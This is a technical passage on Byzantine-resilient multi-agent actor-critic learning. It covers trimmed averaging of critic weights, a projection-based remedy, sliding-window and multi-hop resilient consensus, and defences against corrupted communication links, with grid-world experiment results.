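Figura and colleagues use three honest robots to illustrate a further problem, which arises when a critic has several weights. The robots earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They estimate the team-average reward as $\lambda_1+\lambda_2 s$, so the correct weights are 2 and −4. A fourth, faulty robot keeps sending 5 and −10 as its weights. For each weight, the honest robots discard the largest and smallest of the four values. The false 5 makes them drop the lowest honest $\lambda_1$, and the false −10 makes them drop the highest honest $\lambda_2$. If both states are equally likely and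 the learning steps are small, the weights settle near 3.5 and −6. The honest robots then estimate the team-average reward in state 0 at about 3.5, although none of them earns more than 3 there.

The remedy uses the fact that all robots have the same features. A learning step can only move a robot's critic along the current feature vector $\phi$, so a receiver can estimate the sender's temporal-difference error from the weights it sends:

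$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{\phi^\top(\tilde v_j-v_i)}{\alpha\,\|\phi\|^2}.$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the sender's critic after its learning step and $v_i$ is the receiver's critic before its own. The estimate is exact if both critics had the same weights before the step. The receiver discards the extreme errors, averages the rest and uses the average for one learning step. A faulty robot can influence only this one average, however many weights it sends. In the example, discarding the largest and smallest errors gives estimates of 2.5 and −2.5, which are within the honest range but differ from the correct 2 and −2.

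The theorem assumes at most $H$ Byzantine agents, a $(2H+1)$-robust network at every step, and Byzantine policies that eventually stop changing. Then, with probability one, the honest agents' critics converge to a neighbourhood of the right solution, and their policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team. They converge only to a neighbourhood because, after trimming, the rows of the weight matrix sum to one but the columns may not, so some agents' rewards count for more than others'. The neighbourhood shrinks to a point if all honest agents receive the same rewards.

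The proof relies on a lemma that each round of trimmed averaging reduces the squared disagreement. As with plain averaging, this can fail when the rows of the weight matrix sum to one but the columns don't, even on a connected network. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

In the experiments, five agents on a 6×6 grid each had to find the shortest path to a target without colliding. They trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs.

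| Fifth agent | Without trimming | With $H=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | near-optimal policies | nearly identical |
| Greedy: ignores the others' critics | the others serve its objective | the others succeed |
| Faulty: sends constant weights | the others do poorly | the others succeed |
| Strategic: trains the shared critic to harm the others | the others minimise their own returns | near-optimal policies |

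These agents used neural networks, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They used the projection only for the output layer and trimmed the hidden layers' weights directly. Each agent's reward depended mostly on its own position, and the experiments didn't include agents that learned alone for comparison. The experiments show that trimming blocks these attacks, but not how much useful information agents still get from each other.

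### Robustness over a window

Robots that meet too few others at once can use remembered messages. In *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents* (2017), Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues proposed that each agent trim and average all the values it has received within a sliding window of length $T$. According to *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024), this guarantees agreement if the links within each window together form a $(2F+1)$-robust network, where $F$ is the largest number of faulty neighbours any honest agent has. The ten robots that meet in pairs would no longer be stuck, because with a window of 45 steps each would have values from all nine others to trim.

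Memory doesn't help a team with a single courier. Each parked robot hears only from the courier, so with $H=1$ it discards everything it hears, however long it remembers. Relaying the other robots' messages doesn't help either, because a faulty courier could change them all. One courier is enough for joint connectivity, but this design needs three to protect against one faulty robot. The three couriers provide a 3-robust network if the team has at least five robots and each courier meets every other robot, including the other couriers, within the window.

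*Sufficient and Necessary Condition for Resilient Consensus under Time-Varying Topologies* (Wen, Lv and colleagues, 2020) defines a joint form of robustness that is necessary and sufficient for ordinary trimmed averaging without memory. The example of robots that meet in pairs shows that this condition must require more than a robust union graph. Without memory, enough links into a group must be live at the same step.

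Relaying messages can reduce the number of direct links needed. Yuan and Ishii show this for trimmed averaging in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), where they also analyse delayed messages. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient joint condition for honest followers to reach a leader's value despite Byzantine agents, provided this value eventually stays constant. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) studies agreement among only some of the followers in networks that may change in any way.

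These guarantees over windows apply to agents that average fixed starting values or follow a constant value. Learning agents' values keep changing, so remembered messages go out of date. With learning steps of size $\alpha$ and corrections of at most $g$, a critic that is $T$ steps old differs from the current one by roughly $T\alpha g$. This difference vanishes as $\alpha$ shrinks, so trimming remembered weights directly would probably still lead to agreement. But the projection method divides by $\alpha$, which leaves an error of order $Tg$ that doesn't vanish.

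### When only the links are corrupted

Learning can have stronger guarantees if all agents are honest and an attacker can only change messages in transit. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), each agent sends its critic and reward model to its neighbours, which pass them on once. If the attacker can corrupt one transmission per step, an agent accepts a message only if at least two identical copies arrive by different routes.

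At every step, any two agents must have either at least three routes between them or none, counting the direct link and each common neighbour as a route. The pairs with at least three routes must also connect the team. Two agents then either both accept each other's messages or both reject them, so the agents can use doubly stochastic weights. They converge to exactly the same critics as without an attack. Checking this condition takes time of order $N^3$, while checking robustness is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

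In tests with ten agents and one or two corrupted links, the method matched a team that was not attacked, while trimmed averaging and the projection method earned less. The network changed every 20 episodes but always met the condition. The Q-learning version needs seven routes instead of three, because its attacker can corrupt a link in both directions and can choose a new link in each of the two rounds. In a test on a fixed network with one attacked link, the Q-learning version found the best pair of robots for all six tasks, while a trimmed method chose the wrong pair for four.

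This check does not protect against a robot that never updates. Such a robot sends the same wrong critic to everyone, so the copies match and its neighbours accept them.

The actor-critic proof could probably be extended to joint connectivity, as long as any agent that accepts another's messages at a given step also has its own accepted by that agent, and the accepted links together connect the team over each window. But the separate routes between two agents must still be available at the same step, and two robots that meet alone have only one route between them.
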